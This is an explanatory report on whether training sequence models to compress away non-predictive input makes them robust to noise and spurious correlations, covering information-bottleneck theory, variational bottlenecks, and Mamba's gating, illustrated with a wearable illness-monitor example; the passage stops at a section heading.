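# Does compressing away non-predictive input make sequence models robust to noise and spurious correlations?

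## What does it mean for a sequence model to compress its input?

A sequence model is a program that reads data in order (words, audio samples, a night of heart-rate readings) and uses it to predict something, such as the next word, tomorrow's reading, or whether the wearer of a sensor is falling ill. The model computes a representation, a set of internal numbers, from the input and makes its prediction from that. The representation rarely keeps everything in the input, and since the 1990s researchers have asked what it should leave out. The usual answer is whatever doesn't help the prediction. Many researchers add that leaving this out also helps the model predict better when conditions change. For example, in *Rethinking Selectivity in State Space Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a model to compress its history as far as it can without losing predictive power, and expect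 it to ignore "non-causal noise and spurious patterns" as a result. A large part of the question is whether noise and spurious patterns can be treated alike.

### How sequence models carry the past

A recurrent network keeps a single block of numbers, the hidden state, and at every step replaces it with a function of the old state and the new input. A state space model does this with a simple linear rule:

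h_t = A·h_(t−1) + B·x_t,  y_t = C·h_t

Here x_t is the new input, h_t is the hidden state and y_t is the output. A controls how fast old content fades, B controls what the new input adds to the state, and C controls what the model reads from it. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) lets B, C and the step size of the update depend on the current input, so the model can store one input and ignore the next.

A transformer's attention mechanism instead stores a separate entry for every token (a word or piece of a word) and uses the whole list for each new prediction. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024) calls this list a hidden state too, but it grows in proportion to the length of the text, while a recurrent model's memory stays constant (*Dynamic Compression in Recurrent Networks*, 2026). Gu and Dao argue that attention therefore doesn't compress its context at all, and that a recurrent model's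 performance is limited by how well it compresses its context. Many recent language models combine the two designs. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes one, Jamba, which has roughly one full-attention layer for every seven Mamba layers.

A fixed-size state forces a model to discard some information, but doesn't determine which information. The size of a representation is also different from the amount of information it holds. A thousand numbers that only ever appear in two configurations hold at most one bit in total, and a transformer that keeps every past token may still predict from a final vector that carries very little information about the text. Achille and Soatto (2017) state explicitly in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* that a representation can be minimal in information without having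 few dimensions. In any of the three architectures, compression in this sense means keeping fewer bits of information about the input.

Engineers also use "compressing a model" to mean pruning its weights (deleting the less useful ones) or quantising them (storing each with fewer digits). This makes the model smaller, which is a separate matter from how much information its representation keeps about the input.

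### Counting in bits

*Real-time alerting system for COVID-19 and other stress events using wearable data* (Alavi, Bogu and colleagues, 2021) tested a smartwatch system meant to detect when its wearer may be coming down with an infection. It raised an alert when the wearer's overnight resting heart rate departed from their own baseline. Of 84 infected participants, 67 got an alert by the time symptoms began or, if they had none, by the time of diagnosis.

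In an invented version with round numbers, each night's record has two yes-or-no entries, one for whether the pulse was raised and one for whether the sensor flickered. The flicker is as random as a coin toss. Half the nights come just before an illness. The pulse matches the outcome (raised before illness, normal otherwise) on 80% of nights.

Entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures uncertainty about X. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The monitor's input, two independent fair coins, has 2 bits, and the illness has 1. Mutual information, I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B), is how much learning B reduces uncertainty about A. Knowing the pulse turns the illness from a 50/50 question into an 80/20 one, which has an entropy of 0.72 bits. So the pulse carries 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits of information about the illness, while the flicker carries none.

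### Sufficient, minimal, and the trade between them

Let X be the input, Y the target, and Z the representation the model computes from X, possibly with some randomness. Achille and Soatto call Z sufficient for Y if I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), which is the maximum possible because processing the input can't create information about the target. They call a sufficient Z minimal if no other sufficient representation has a smaller I(X;Z).

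The monitor could copy both entries. The copy holds 2 bits about the input and 0.28 bits about the illness, so it is sufficient. A copy is always sufficient, as Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun (2023) note in *To Compress or Not to Compress*, so the definition also requires the representation to be minimal. The minimal sufficient representation keeps the pulse and drops the flicker, which leaves 1 bit about the input and still 0.28 bits about the illness.

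For a sequence, X is the history so far and Y is the future. In *Constrained latent state modeling*, Quellec (2026) defines the current state as sufficient if the future has the same probabilities given that state as given the entire past. Wang and colleagues require a hidden state to be both sufficient in this sense and minimal, and they don't allow any loss of predictive power in exchange for a more compact state.

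Real data seldom permit such a clean cut. Most distributions have no exact minimal sufficient statistic, Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun explain, so the practical goal is a trade. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) proposed it in *The information bottleneck method*: squeeze the input through a narrow code and keep what the code reveals about a second variable. In the notation above, one looks for the Z that minimises

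β·I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y)

The first term is the compression penalty and β is its weight. With β at 0.1, copying both entries scores 0.2 − 0.28 = −0.08, keeping the pulse alone scores −0.18, and keeping nothing scores 0, so the pulse alone is the best of the three. With β at 0.5 the pulse costs more than it earns and the empty representation wins. Blurred versions of the pulse, with some entries flipped at random, fill the range between, so a rising β wears information away gradually. As β shrinks towards zero, the best representation approaches the minimal sufficient one. (Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a large network, so training methods put bounds in their place.)

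Papers differ on which term the weight multiplies. Tishby and colleagues put β on the prediction term, so in their paper a β of zero collapses everything to a single point and a large β preserves fine detail. Achille and Soatto put the weight on the compression term, as in the formula here, and so do Wang and colleagues, who call it λ.

In this scheme, what counts as relevant depends on the chosen target. Tishby and colleagues give the example of speech, where a transcript has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave but keeps all the information about the words. If the task is instead to identify the speaker, the relevant information is in the voice, which the transcript omits.

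### Four kinds of input

A real monitor takes in much more than a pulse and a flicker. For the question of robustness, its inputs fall into four kinds.

A nuisance, such as the flicker, affects the input but is statistically independent of the target, so I(N;Y) = 0. This is Achille and Soatto's strict definition, and some use the term more loosely. Quellec's examples of nuisances, acquisition conditions and subject identity, meet the definition only if ill and healthy people are spread evenly across them. Independence holds for the distribution the data come from, but a small sample can depart from it. Among thirty wearers, pure noise may correlate with illness by chance, and a model that memorises the coincidence will fail on new wearers.

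A stable feature has the same relation to the target in training and in use. The overnight pulse is the obvious candidate, because infection raises it in next year's wearers much as it did in this year's. A stable feature can still cause false alarms, as in the study by Alavi and colleagues, where stress, alcohol and travel also set off alerts.

A spurious feature predicts the target in training through a relation that can change or vanish later. Suppose the researchers recruited most of their ill wearers at a hospital that hands out one type of watch, and most of the healthy ones at an office that hands out another. If the type of watch matches the outcome on 90% of nights, it carries 0.53 bits about illness, nearly twice as much as the pulse. If the next group gets watches at random, the figure falls to zero. A trained model that relies on the type of watch has learned a shortcut.

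This happens with real equipment, as Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) show in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*. They examined four medical scanners of the same make and model, which image tissue with laser pulses and ultrasound. Each scanner left its own traces in the images, such as sensor noise and the effects of broken elements. Even after the researchers corrected the visible artefacts, a network could identify the scanner from an image without error. They then trained networks to detect artery disease. When device and disease were correlated in the training data, the classifier did well on test data with the same correlation, but got steadily worse as the correlation weakened or reversed. A classifier trained without the correlation performed consistently across the test sets. At the maximum correlation, the network relied on the device alone.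 Models trained on wrist data could take similar shortcuts. *Sensor wide association studies in digital medicine* warns that brands filter and calibrate their signals differently, and *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* points out that models can often recognise the individual wearer.

A redundant feature predicts the target but adds nothing once another feature is known. For example, the average gap between heartbeats is the pulse in another unit. On its own, the gap carries the same 0.28 bits about illness as the pulse, but it adds no information once the pulse is known. In symbols, I(G;Y|R) = 0, where G is the gap, Y is illness and R is the pulse. A redundant feature differs from a nuisance, which doesn't help predict the target even on its own.

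| Kind of input | In the monitor | Bits about illness in training | After watches are handed out at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | sensor flicker | 0 | 0 |
| Stable feature | overnight pulse | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Spurious feature | model of watch | 0.53 | 0 |
| Redundant feature | gap between heartbeats | 0.28 alone, 0 given the pulse | unchanged |

### Non-predictive is not the same as non-causal

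Neither the flicker nor the model of watch causes an infection, so both are non-causal, but only the flicker is non-predictive. Mutual information measures how reliably two things go together in the data, whatever the reason. A compression penalty that removes noise can therefore leave a shortcut in place.

The literature often blurs the two properties. Wang and colleagues promise protection against both noise and spurious patterns, and their robustness theorem covers "non-causal" perturbations. But the theorem defines these as disturbances that are independent of the future once the true signal is known, which is a condition on prediction. The watch doesn't meet this condition, because in the training data it helps predict illness even when the pulse is known.

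Papers disagree about what makes a correlation "spurious". *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) objects to the definition in an earlier survey, *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in which a spurious correlation links the target to a "non-predictive" feature. The objection seems right, because a correlation can be perfect in the data and still be spurious. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, reserves the word for correlated features that a classifier uses, which this report calls shortcuts. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) sorted 287 papers by why they consider such correlations a problem. It found that 44% cited a failure to generalise to new data, 36% irrelevance to the task and 28% harm, with some papers in more than one group. Failure to generalise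 is the sense that matters for robustness.

Non-causal features can be useful for prediction, too. A raised pulse helps the monitor detect an infection even though it is an effect of the infection. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes this situation with a chain in which A causes B and B causes C. One can predict B well from C until something else interferes with C. For the monitor, that might be a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart. Causes can also be non-predictive. If every wearer in the data lives with an infected person, exposure is a cause of illness but carries zero bits about who falls ill, because it never varies.

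### Robust to what?

"Robust" can mean at least three different things. Robustness to noise means that predictions stay accurate when random disturbances unrelated to the target enter the input, such as those from a loose strap or a dropped reading on a pulse monitor. The link between pulse and illness is unchanged, but the model has to find it in noisier data.

Under distribution shift, the data a model receives after training differ from its training data. Extra noise is a mild case. A change in the relation between a feature and the target is harder to handle, as when the hospital and the office swap suppliers. The watch then matches the outcome on only 10% of nights. It still carries 0.53 bits about illness, because reversing its prediction would give the right answer on the other 90%. But a model that applies the old rule to the watch will be wrong on those nights.

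In a deliberate attack, someone chooses the disturbance to mislead the model. For example, an employee who has to wear the monitor and wants a clean record might look for a small change to the signal that flips the model's output. A model that performs well on average under random noise may still fail, because the attacker needs only the worst case. Attackers can also tamper with the training data. In a backdoor attack, they add a few examples that pair a trigger, such as a small coloured patch in a picture, with a label of their choice, and the model then gives that label whenever the trigger appears. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* classes such triggers as deliberately planted spurious features.

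## Why should discarding non-predictive information make a model more robust?

The basic argument for compression is that a model can't react to information its representation leaves out. If the pulse monitor's representation contains no information about sensor flicker, more flicker shouldn't change the monitor's predictions. Compression may also help a model learn from fewer examples, because a less detailed representation contains fewer coincidences to memorise. There is evidence that ordinary training doesn't always discard useless details, so getting these benefits may require training the model explicitly to compress.

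### A limit on how much noise gets through

Achille and Soatto call a representation Z invariant to a nuisance N if I(Z;N) = 0. They prove that for any nuisance, and any sufficient representation computed from the input X,

I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(X;Y)

The right-hand side is the number of bits of information Z contains about the input minus the number the input contains about the target Y. The proof has four steps.

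1. The model computes Z from X alone, so Z can't hold more information about the target and the nuisance together than it holds about X. In symbols, I(Z;Y,N) ≤ I(Z;X).
2. Information about a pair splits into two parts, I(Z;Y,N) = I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y|N). Therefore I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y|N).
3. Y and N are independent, so knowing N alone leaves the uncertainty about Y at H(Y). Knowing N as well as Z can only lower the uncertainty that Z leaves. Hence I(Z;Y|N) ≥ I(Z;Y).
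4. Z is sufficient, so I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). Putting this into the second step gives the bound.

Suppose an input has four fair, independent bits, where one is the label and three are noise, so I(X;Y) = 1. A representation that copies the input has I(Z;X) = 4, so the bound on nuisance information is 4 − 1 = 3 bits, and the copy contains all three. Dropping one noise bit lowers the bound to two. The minimal sufficient representation keeps only the label bit, so its bound is 1 − 1 = 0.

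The attraction for an engineer is that nobody has to list the nuisances in advance. Achille and Soatto illustrate this with a network that recognises 40 attributes in photographs of faces. They generated new images to match the network's representation of a photograph, and repeated this with stronger and stronger compression. Backgrounds and hairstyles in the generated images became random, while hair colour, sex and expression stayed the same. (The penalty in this experiment fell on the information in the network's weights, which in their theory also limits the information in the representation.)

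The limit reaches zero only when the input fully determines the label. In the monitor, only 0.28 of the pulse's 1 bit is about illness, so the bound still allows 0.72 bits of nuisance information. A sufficient representation can actually contain some of this. Suppose that on a fifth of nights alcohol raises the pulse whether or not the wearer is falling ill, on another fifth a beta blocker keeps it normal, and on the rest it matches the outcome exactly. This gives the 80% match from before. Alcohol and medication are then a nuisance by the strict definition, yet the pulse carries 0.4 bits about them, and no sufficient representation can remove those bits without losing the pulse. If more wearers start taking beta blockers, the monitor will get worse however well it compresses. If it also recorded drinking and medication, a sufficient representation would have to keep those entries, because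 they indicate when the pulse is reliable.

Achille and Soatto argue that this complication is small because the input usually determines the label almost completely. That is plausible for face recognition but much less so for forecasting, where even the whole past leaves a lot of uncertainty about the future.

### The same argument for a history

Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, describe the ideal summary of a sequence's past for predicting its future. They group two histories together if both give the same probabilities for everything that may follow, and they call each group a causal state. Knowing the group predicts the future as well as knowing the full history, and any other summary that predicts equally well must distinguish the same groups. The causal state is therefore the minimal sufficient representation of the past. The definition uses only probabilities,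 so a causal state, despite its name, can depend on features that have no causal effect.

Suppose someone wearing a sleep sensor never has two restless nights in a row. The night after a calm one is equally likely to be calm or restless, so one night in three is restless on average. The sensor also flickers at random. A ten-night log of rest and flicker has about 17 bits of entropy, but only the most recent night's rest helps predict future nights. The process therefore has two causal states, and storing the current one takes 0.92 bits. Those 0.92 bits provide 0.25 bits of information about the future.

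Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, Complexity, and Learning*, call the mutual information between past and future the predictive information. They show that it grows more slowly than the length of the record, so the predictive share of the record's information shrinks towards zero as the record gets longer. In the example, the predictive information stays at 0.25 bits, while a hundred-night log has about 167 bits of entropy. A recurrent network could in principle carry only the predictive part, because the next causal state depends only on the current one and the new observation.

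Noise that is correlated over time complicates this. If a sensor that flickers tonight is more likely to flicker tomorrow, and the model has to predict tomorrow's full reading, then tonight's flicker is predictive and the causal state includes it. If the model only has to predict illness, the same flicker can still be irrelevant. A model trained to predict its whole next input may therefore keep noise that it could discard if it had a narrower target.

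### Fewer details, fewer coincidences

The statistical argument is that grouping inputs that differ only in non-predictive information puts more training examples in each group, which weakens chance patterns. In the four-bit example, 160 training examples give about ten of each of the 16 possible inputs, but grouping them by the label bit gives about 80 per group. Theorists have tried to derive from this a limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error on new data and its error on the training data.

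*Learning and generalization with the information bottleneck* (Shamir, Sabato and Tishby, 2010) instead bounds the difference between the information Z appears to hold about the target in a sample of m examples and the information it really holds. With high probability, this difference is at most a quantity that grows with I(X;Z) and shrinks roughly as 1/√m, even if one chooses Z by looking at the sample. But the result requires finite sets of inputs and targets, and the paper only loosely ties this error in measured information to classification mistakes.

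The bound also contains a constant at least as large as the number of possible inputs, as Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019) point out in *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?*. The guarantee becomes useful only once the sample has covered almost every possible input several times. Thirty yes-or-no readings already have more than a billion possible histories, so the training data for a sequence model can't realistically meet this condition.

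Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, bound the generalisation gap itself. Call the part of the network that computes Z from X the encoder. For an encoder chosen without looking at the n training examples, the gap is at most about

√((I(X;Z|Y) + 1) / n)

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. I(X;Z|Y) is the information Z keeps about the input beyond what it says about the target. For a sufficient representation it equals I(X;Z) − I(X;Y), the surplus from the nuisance bound, so the same quantity limits both the noise that gets through and the room for memorising. In the four-bit example, removing the three surplus bits takes the expression from √(4/n) to √(1/n), the same improvement as four times as much data.

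But most networks learn the encoder from the training data, and then the guarantee fails. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues give a counterexample in which the encoder outputs the correct label for every training input and anything for other inputs. For two equally common labels, this representation holds one bit, is sufficient on the training set and gives a perfect training score, but it can be worthless on new inputs. A penalty on I(X;Z) can't rule out this encoder, because its representation is already as compressed as a useful one can be.

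Kawaguchi and colleagues repair the bound by adding a second term, I(φ;S), the information the encoder φ holds about the training set S:

√((I(X;Z|Y) + I(φ;S)) / n)

again roughly. An encoder that memorises labels scores badly on the new term. The result assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from one distribution, which overlapping stretches of a single wearer's record are not. In an experiment with 540 networks trained on small photographs, the two terms together had a correlation of 0.85 with the generalisation gap, against 0.72 for the best measure of the representation alone. When the researchers compared only rankings, the advantage nearly vanished (0.86 against 0.85).

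I(X;Z) is also infinite for many ordinary networks, those that compute Z from continuous inputs without randomness, and any bound containing it is then true but uninformative. Adding noise can fix this. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (2026) proves that I(X;Z) is always finite in networks with continuous dropout, which applies random noise to the units. Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2025), in *Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors*, instead replace mutual information with the number of bits needed to describe the representations of training and test examples, using a code that treats the two sets alike. A penalty based on this measure outperformed the standard bottleneck penalty in their image experiments.

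The most recent work looks at the network's parameters rather than its representation. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that the encoder term can't exceed the average length of a code for the parameters. They also propose a measure that needs no test data. To compute it, one trains the network on growing portions of the training set, adds up how badly it predicts the labels in each next portion, and subtracts how badly the final network predicts all of them. This measure correlated above 0.9 with the generalisation error on two standard image datasets.

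Whether compressed representations generalise better in practice is hard to test when I(X;Z) is infinite or difficult to estimate. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) avoided infinite values by using units that are either on or off. They reduced the estimation problem by measuring only layers small enough for the available data (about ten units for 10,000 samples). In most of their experiments, I(X;Z) ended at least a quarter below its peak. But the more compressed networks weren't consistently more accurate, and the relationship varied with the task, the architecture and the regularisation (penalties meant to prevent overfitting).

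The statistical argument is weaker than the invariance argument because it supports compression only when the encoder is also simple, and because it concerns new data from the training distribution.

### Networks can learn features that are no use to them

Training alone doesn't always make a network discard features unrelated to the label, even though relying on them shouldn't improve its predictions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Feature Contamination* that, in their setting, training discards these features in linear networks but not in a common kind of non-linear network.

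The artificial data have two labels, +1 and −1. Each example is a sum of core features, whose sign matches the label, and background features, whose strength is a random number between 0 and 1 regardless of the label. The core features alone can predict the label perfectly, and they point in different directions from the background features, so a network does not have to mix the two. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their weighted input is negative.

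During training, many neurons come to respond to nearly all examples of one label and almost none of the other. A neuron learns only from the examples it responds to. Examples with its own label push its weights towards the features they contain, including the background, and examples with the other label push the weights away. Suppose the labels are equally common and a background feature has an average strength of 0.5. A neuron that responds to every example gets a push of 0.25 in each direction, and the two cancel. A neuron that responds to only one label gets only the push towards the feature, so the feature builds up in its weights even though it doesn't predict the label.

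This does no harm until the data changes. In the test data, Zhang and colleagues made the background strengths negative and left the core features unchanged. The negative values lower a neuron's input and can switch it off, so it also stops responding to the core features it had learned to detect. They prove that the loss approaches zero on the training distribution but not on the shifted one. Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, doesn't prevent this failure. Linear neurons barely accumulate the background features.

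The theorem covers a small network on artificial data, and the evidence from large networks is less direct. In one experiment, the researchers added red borders to photographs. The borders were unrelated to the labels, but the features a deep network learned still became visibly redder. In another, they trained new networks to reproduce the representations of image models that cope well with distribution shift. The new networks did about as well as the original models on familiar data. On shifted versions of ImageNet, a large photo collection, they closed only about half of the robustness gap between standard models and the originals.

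Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations can't explain this shortfall, because a copy and its original should inherit the same ones. But the copies learned from narrower data, and may have found shortcuts to the original's representation that the original never used.

The study gives a reason to want a compression penalty but doesn't test one. Zhang and colleagues also conjecture that training on very diverse data leaves the useless features in the representation but arranges them so that they interfere less with the useful ones. If so, a model could become more robust without discarding anything.

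### When the feature does predict the target

The background strengths in that test lay outside the range the network saw in training. I(Z;N) is an average over the training distribution, so even a value of zero doesn't constrain how the representation responds to new kinds of noise. When the input determines the label, a minimal representation still protects against changes in how often the training noise occurs.

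Alesiani, Yu and Yu (2021), in *Gated Information Bottleneck for Generalization in Sequential Environments*, extend the argument to changing environments. In their example, a cow may stand on green pasture or dry ground. They assume that the picture's content, which determines the label, is independent of the surroundings. The surroundings are then a nuisance, and the bound applies. If most cows in the training pictures stand on grass and most other animals don't, the assumption is false and the grass is a spurious feature.

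The proof fails for a spurious feature because its third step requires the feature to be independent of the target. Suppose the type of watch matched the outcome on every night in the training data, instead of on 90% of them. A representation that stored only the type of watch would then be sufficient and, at one bit, minimal. Its surplus would be 1 − 1 = 0, even though it held a full bit about the watch. It would discard the pulse, which adds no information about the outcome once the type of watch is known.

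## How is a sequence model trained to discard information?

I(X;Z) is hard to compute in a large network, so training penalises a substitute. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) uses an easily computed upper bound as the substitute. The method adds noise to the representation and penalises any signal that can be distinguished from the noise.

### A noisy code and what it costs

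An ordinary encoder computes a fixed list of numbers from each input. In the variational bottleneck, the encoder computes a mean μ and a variance σ² for each number instead, and the model draws the representation z (the code) at random from normal distributions with those means and variances. A decoder receives only z and gives a probability q(y|z) for each possible target y. The designer also picks a prior r(z), a distribution that doesn't depend on the input, usually the standard normal (mean 0, variance 1). The loss for one training example is

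−log q(y|z) + β·KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))

where p(z|x) is the distribution the encoder computes from x. The first term is the ordinary prediction error. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(p(z|x)/r(z)) over draws of z from p(z|x). It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. An input whose code follows the prior exactly costs nothing, but its code is then pure noise.

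Gradients can't pass directly through a random draw, so the model computes z as μ + σ·ε, where the encoder outputs μ and σ, and ε is standard normal noise. The randomness now comes from outside the network, so training can adjust μ and σ as usual.

With a standard normal prior, each number in the code adds

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

to the divergence, as Samaddar, Madireddy and colleagues (2022) write out in *Sparsity-Inducing Categorical Prior Improves Robustness of the Information Bottleneck*. Suppose the pulse monitor gives a raised pulse a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25. The cost is ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386), or about 0.82 nats. (A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. It equals 1.44 bits, so the cost is 1.18 bits.) Moving the mean away from zero accounts for 0.5 nats and shrinking the variance for the other 0.32. A normal pulse, with a mean of −1 and the same variance, costs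 the same.

If the mean also moves up by 0.5 on nights when the sensor flickers and down by 0.5 on the others, the average of μ² rises from 1 to 1.25, which adds 0.125 nats. The flicker can't improve the prediction, so removing this shift lowers the training loss at any β above zero. A shift that depended on the type of watch would survive a small enough β, because it would lower the prediction error in training.

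### An upper bound and a lower bound

Mutual information is itself an average divergence:

I(X;Z) = average over x of KL(p(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here p(z) is the overall distribution of codes, mixed over all inputs. This is the part that is hard to compute, so Alemi and colleagues put the prior in its place. To see the effect, split log(p(z|x)/r(z)) into log(p(z|x)/p(z)) + log(p(z)/r(z)) and take the average:

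average KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z)) = I(X;Z) + KL(p(z) ‖ r(z))

The last term can't be negative, so the average divergence is an upper bound on I(X;Z). The two are equal when the prior matches the overall distribution of codes, as *Evaluating Lossy Compression Rates of Deep Generative Models* (2020) points out.

In the monitor, half the codes centre on 1 and half on −1. They carry about 0.91 bits about the pulse, but the divergence gives an upper bound of 1.18 bits because the codes' distribution has two peaks and the prior is a standard normal. If the encoder gave every night's code a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25, the bound would still be 1.18 bits, although the code would contain no information. A large divergence may therefore mean only that the prior fits badly, although a small one does prove that the code holds little information.

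One remedy is a more flexible prior. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) describes a variant by Fischer that penalises only the surplus, I(X;Z|Y), and doesn't force the codes towards a standard normal. I(X;Z|Y) equals I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y), so this is the same trade-off with a different weight. The variant compared favourably with the original in Fischer's experiments, possibly because of its flexibility.

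A decoder that rebuilds the input gives a bound on the other side. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, show that

H(X) − D ≤ I(X;Z) ≤ R

R, the rate, is the average divergence from the prior. D, the distortion, is the average of −log d(x|z), where d(x|z) is the probability the decoder gives to the true input. The monitor's record of pulse and flicker has 2 bits of entropy. If a decoder recovers both entries perfectly, D is 0 and the code must hold 2 bits. If it recovers the pulse but gives each flicker value probability 1/2, D is 1 and the bound guarantees only that the code holds at least 1 bit.

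Reducing D raises the lower bound, so a model that learns to reconstruct its input has to keep the flicker. Autoencoders reproduce their input from an internal code, and the reconstruction error rewards keeping information. They discard information only because the code is limited in size or because a penalty is added, though people often describe them as compressing their input.

### Where the penalty goes in a sequence model

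The simplest place to put a bottleneck is on a single vector that summarizes the whole sequence. In *Variational Information Bottleneck for Effective Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2021) put a variational bottleneck between the sentence vector from BERT, a transformer pretrained on large amounts of text, and the classifier for a new task. This increased the number of parameters by about 1.2%. They reasoned that a general-purpose sentence vector contains much that any one task doesn't need, which encourages overfitting when examples are few. The classifier receives a noisy code during training and the mean in use.

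A transformer has a vector for every token, so a designer can reduce the number of vectors as well as the information in each. *Learning to Abstract with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck* (Behjati, Fehr and Henderson, 2023) penalises both. The model computes a mean, a variance and a pseudo-count for each vector, where the pseudo-count controls how much weight attention can give that vector. One penalty pulls the means and variances towards those of a standard normal, which reduces the information each vector carries. Another pushes down the total of the pseudo-counts, and the model removes any vector whose pseudo-count reaches zero.

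The model read encyclopedia text letter by letter and learned to restore deleted letters. Training it to reduce reconstruction error therefore preserved content, while the penalties removed redundancy. Behjati and colleagues penalised only the top three of six layers, with a weight that grew from layer to layer. In early trials, equal weights were too weak, and weights that doubled at each layer were too strong. The lower two of the penalised layers kept about 99% of their vectors, and the top one kept about 35%, in groups that often matched whole words.

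For forecasting, the natural place to limit information is the state at each time step, which Alemi and colleagues suggest as future work. The state is then drawn from a distribution, and the loss includes that distribution's divergence from a prior at every step. The choice of prior has a large effect. With a fixed prior, a state that holds one fact for a hundred steps is penalized for it a hundred times, which discourages long memory. If the prior is instead predicted from the previous state, the divergence limits only what the new input adds, and carrying old information forward adds no further penalty.

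Other methods remove whole features instead of blurring them. In *Drop-Bottleneck*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021) give each feature X_i a learned probability p_i of turning into zero. The penalty is

β·Σ H(X_i)(1 − p_i)

so a feature with 2 bits of entropy and a drop probability of 0.25 adds 1.5 bits to the sum. The sum is another upper bound on I(X;Z). It counts overlapping features separately, so a duplicate costs as much as the original, and the penalty works against redundant features as well as nuisances. After training, one can keep the features with a drop probability below 0.5, delete the rest and stop drawing random numbers.

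Kim and colleagues used the method for agents that explore a maze. The input is the next observation and the target is the compressed version of the current one. Features that change at random between observations don't help match the two, so their drop probability rises. A poster on the wall can be retained despite the penalty, even if it is irrelevant to the agent's goal, because it appears in both observations.

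Drop-Bottleneck uses the same drop probabilities for every input, whereas Samaddar and colleagues let the code length vary by input. They argue that a very short code limits what the model can represent, while a very long one lets it retain nuisance information.

IB-ERM (information bottleneck with empirical risk minimisation) penalises the variance of each feature across examples. The normal distribution has the highest entropy for a given variance, so lowering the variance lowers the maximum possible entropy. In a network without noise, this need not discard information. Dividing every feature by ten cuts the variance a hundredfold, but the next layer can multiply by ten and recover the original values. If the network adds normal noise of fixed variance s² to a feature of variance v, the feature can transmit at most ½ log₂(1 + v/s²) bits, so penalising the variance limits information.

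### Mamba's gates

Mamba discards input without any of these penalties. At each step, it does the following:

1. It computes a step size Δ_t from the current input x_t, as ln(1 + e^u), where u is a learned linear function of x_t. It also computes B_t and C_t from x_t.
2. It turns the fixed matrix A into a decay factor, exp(Δ_t·A), which sets how much of the old state survives.
3. It uses Δ_t, A and B_t to compute how strongly x_t enters the state.
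4. It adds the decayed old state to the weighted input, and reads the output from the result through C_t.

Gu and Dao show what this amounts to in the simplest case, with a single number as the state, A = −1 and B = 1. The decay factor is exp(−Δ_t) = 1/(1 + e^u). Calling this 1 − g_t, the weight on the input comes out as g_t, and the update is

h_t = (1 − g_t)·h_(t−1) + g_t·x_t

This is the gate of a classical recurrent network. Suppose the state is 0.8 and the next input is −1. With g_t = 0.01 the new state is 0.782, so the input has almost no effect. With g_t = 0.99 the new state is −0.982, so almost nothing of the old state remains. Even at g_t = 0.01, only 37% of the original state is left after a hundred inputs, so long memory requires g_t to be much closer to zero.

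Gu and Dao test selection, which makes a model's parameters depend on its input, on a task where the model must reproduce a few coloured tokens scattered among blank ones. A model with selection got 97% right, compared with 18% for one with fixed parameters. They call selection a means of compression because it keeps filler such as "um" from taking up room in the model's fixed-size state.

But Mamba learns language by minimising its error on the next token, and no term in that loss penalises storing information. The model learns to close a gate when the input would displace or corrupt something useful. If the state has spare capacity and the later layers can ignore the noise, keeping it out does little to reduce the loss.

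Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) make the related criticism in *KOSS* that selection in Mamba has no explicit objective, and that the gate depends only on the current input and so can't recognise a distractor that resembles a relevant token. The second point is too strong for a full model. Mamba-2, a later version, has a short local memory of recent inputs before the state update (*From Markov to Laplace*, 2025), and the inputs to higher layers already reflect the history that lower layers have processed.

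KOSS replaces the gate with one from the Kalman filter, a method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. For a single directly measured number, the weight on a new measurement is P/(P + R), where P is the uncertainty of the current estimate and R is the variance of the noise. With P = 1 and R = 3, the weight is 0.25. This gives the gate the objective of keeping estimation error small, but the method still doesn't penalise the model for keeping information.

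Training can also shrink the state itself. Chahine, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models*, score each direction of the state by combining how strongly inputs drive it with how strongly it affects the output, and delete low-scoring directions during training. This can remove some nuisances, because a direction that fills up with noise but hardly affects the output gets a low score. The method doesn't limit how many bits the remaining directions hold.

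### Collapse, and the choice of β

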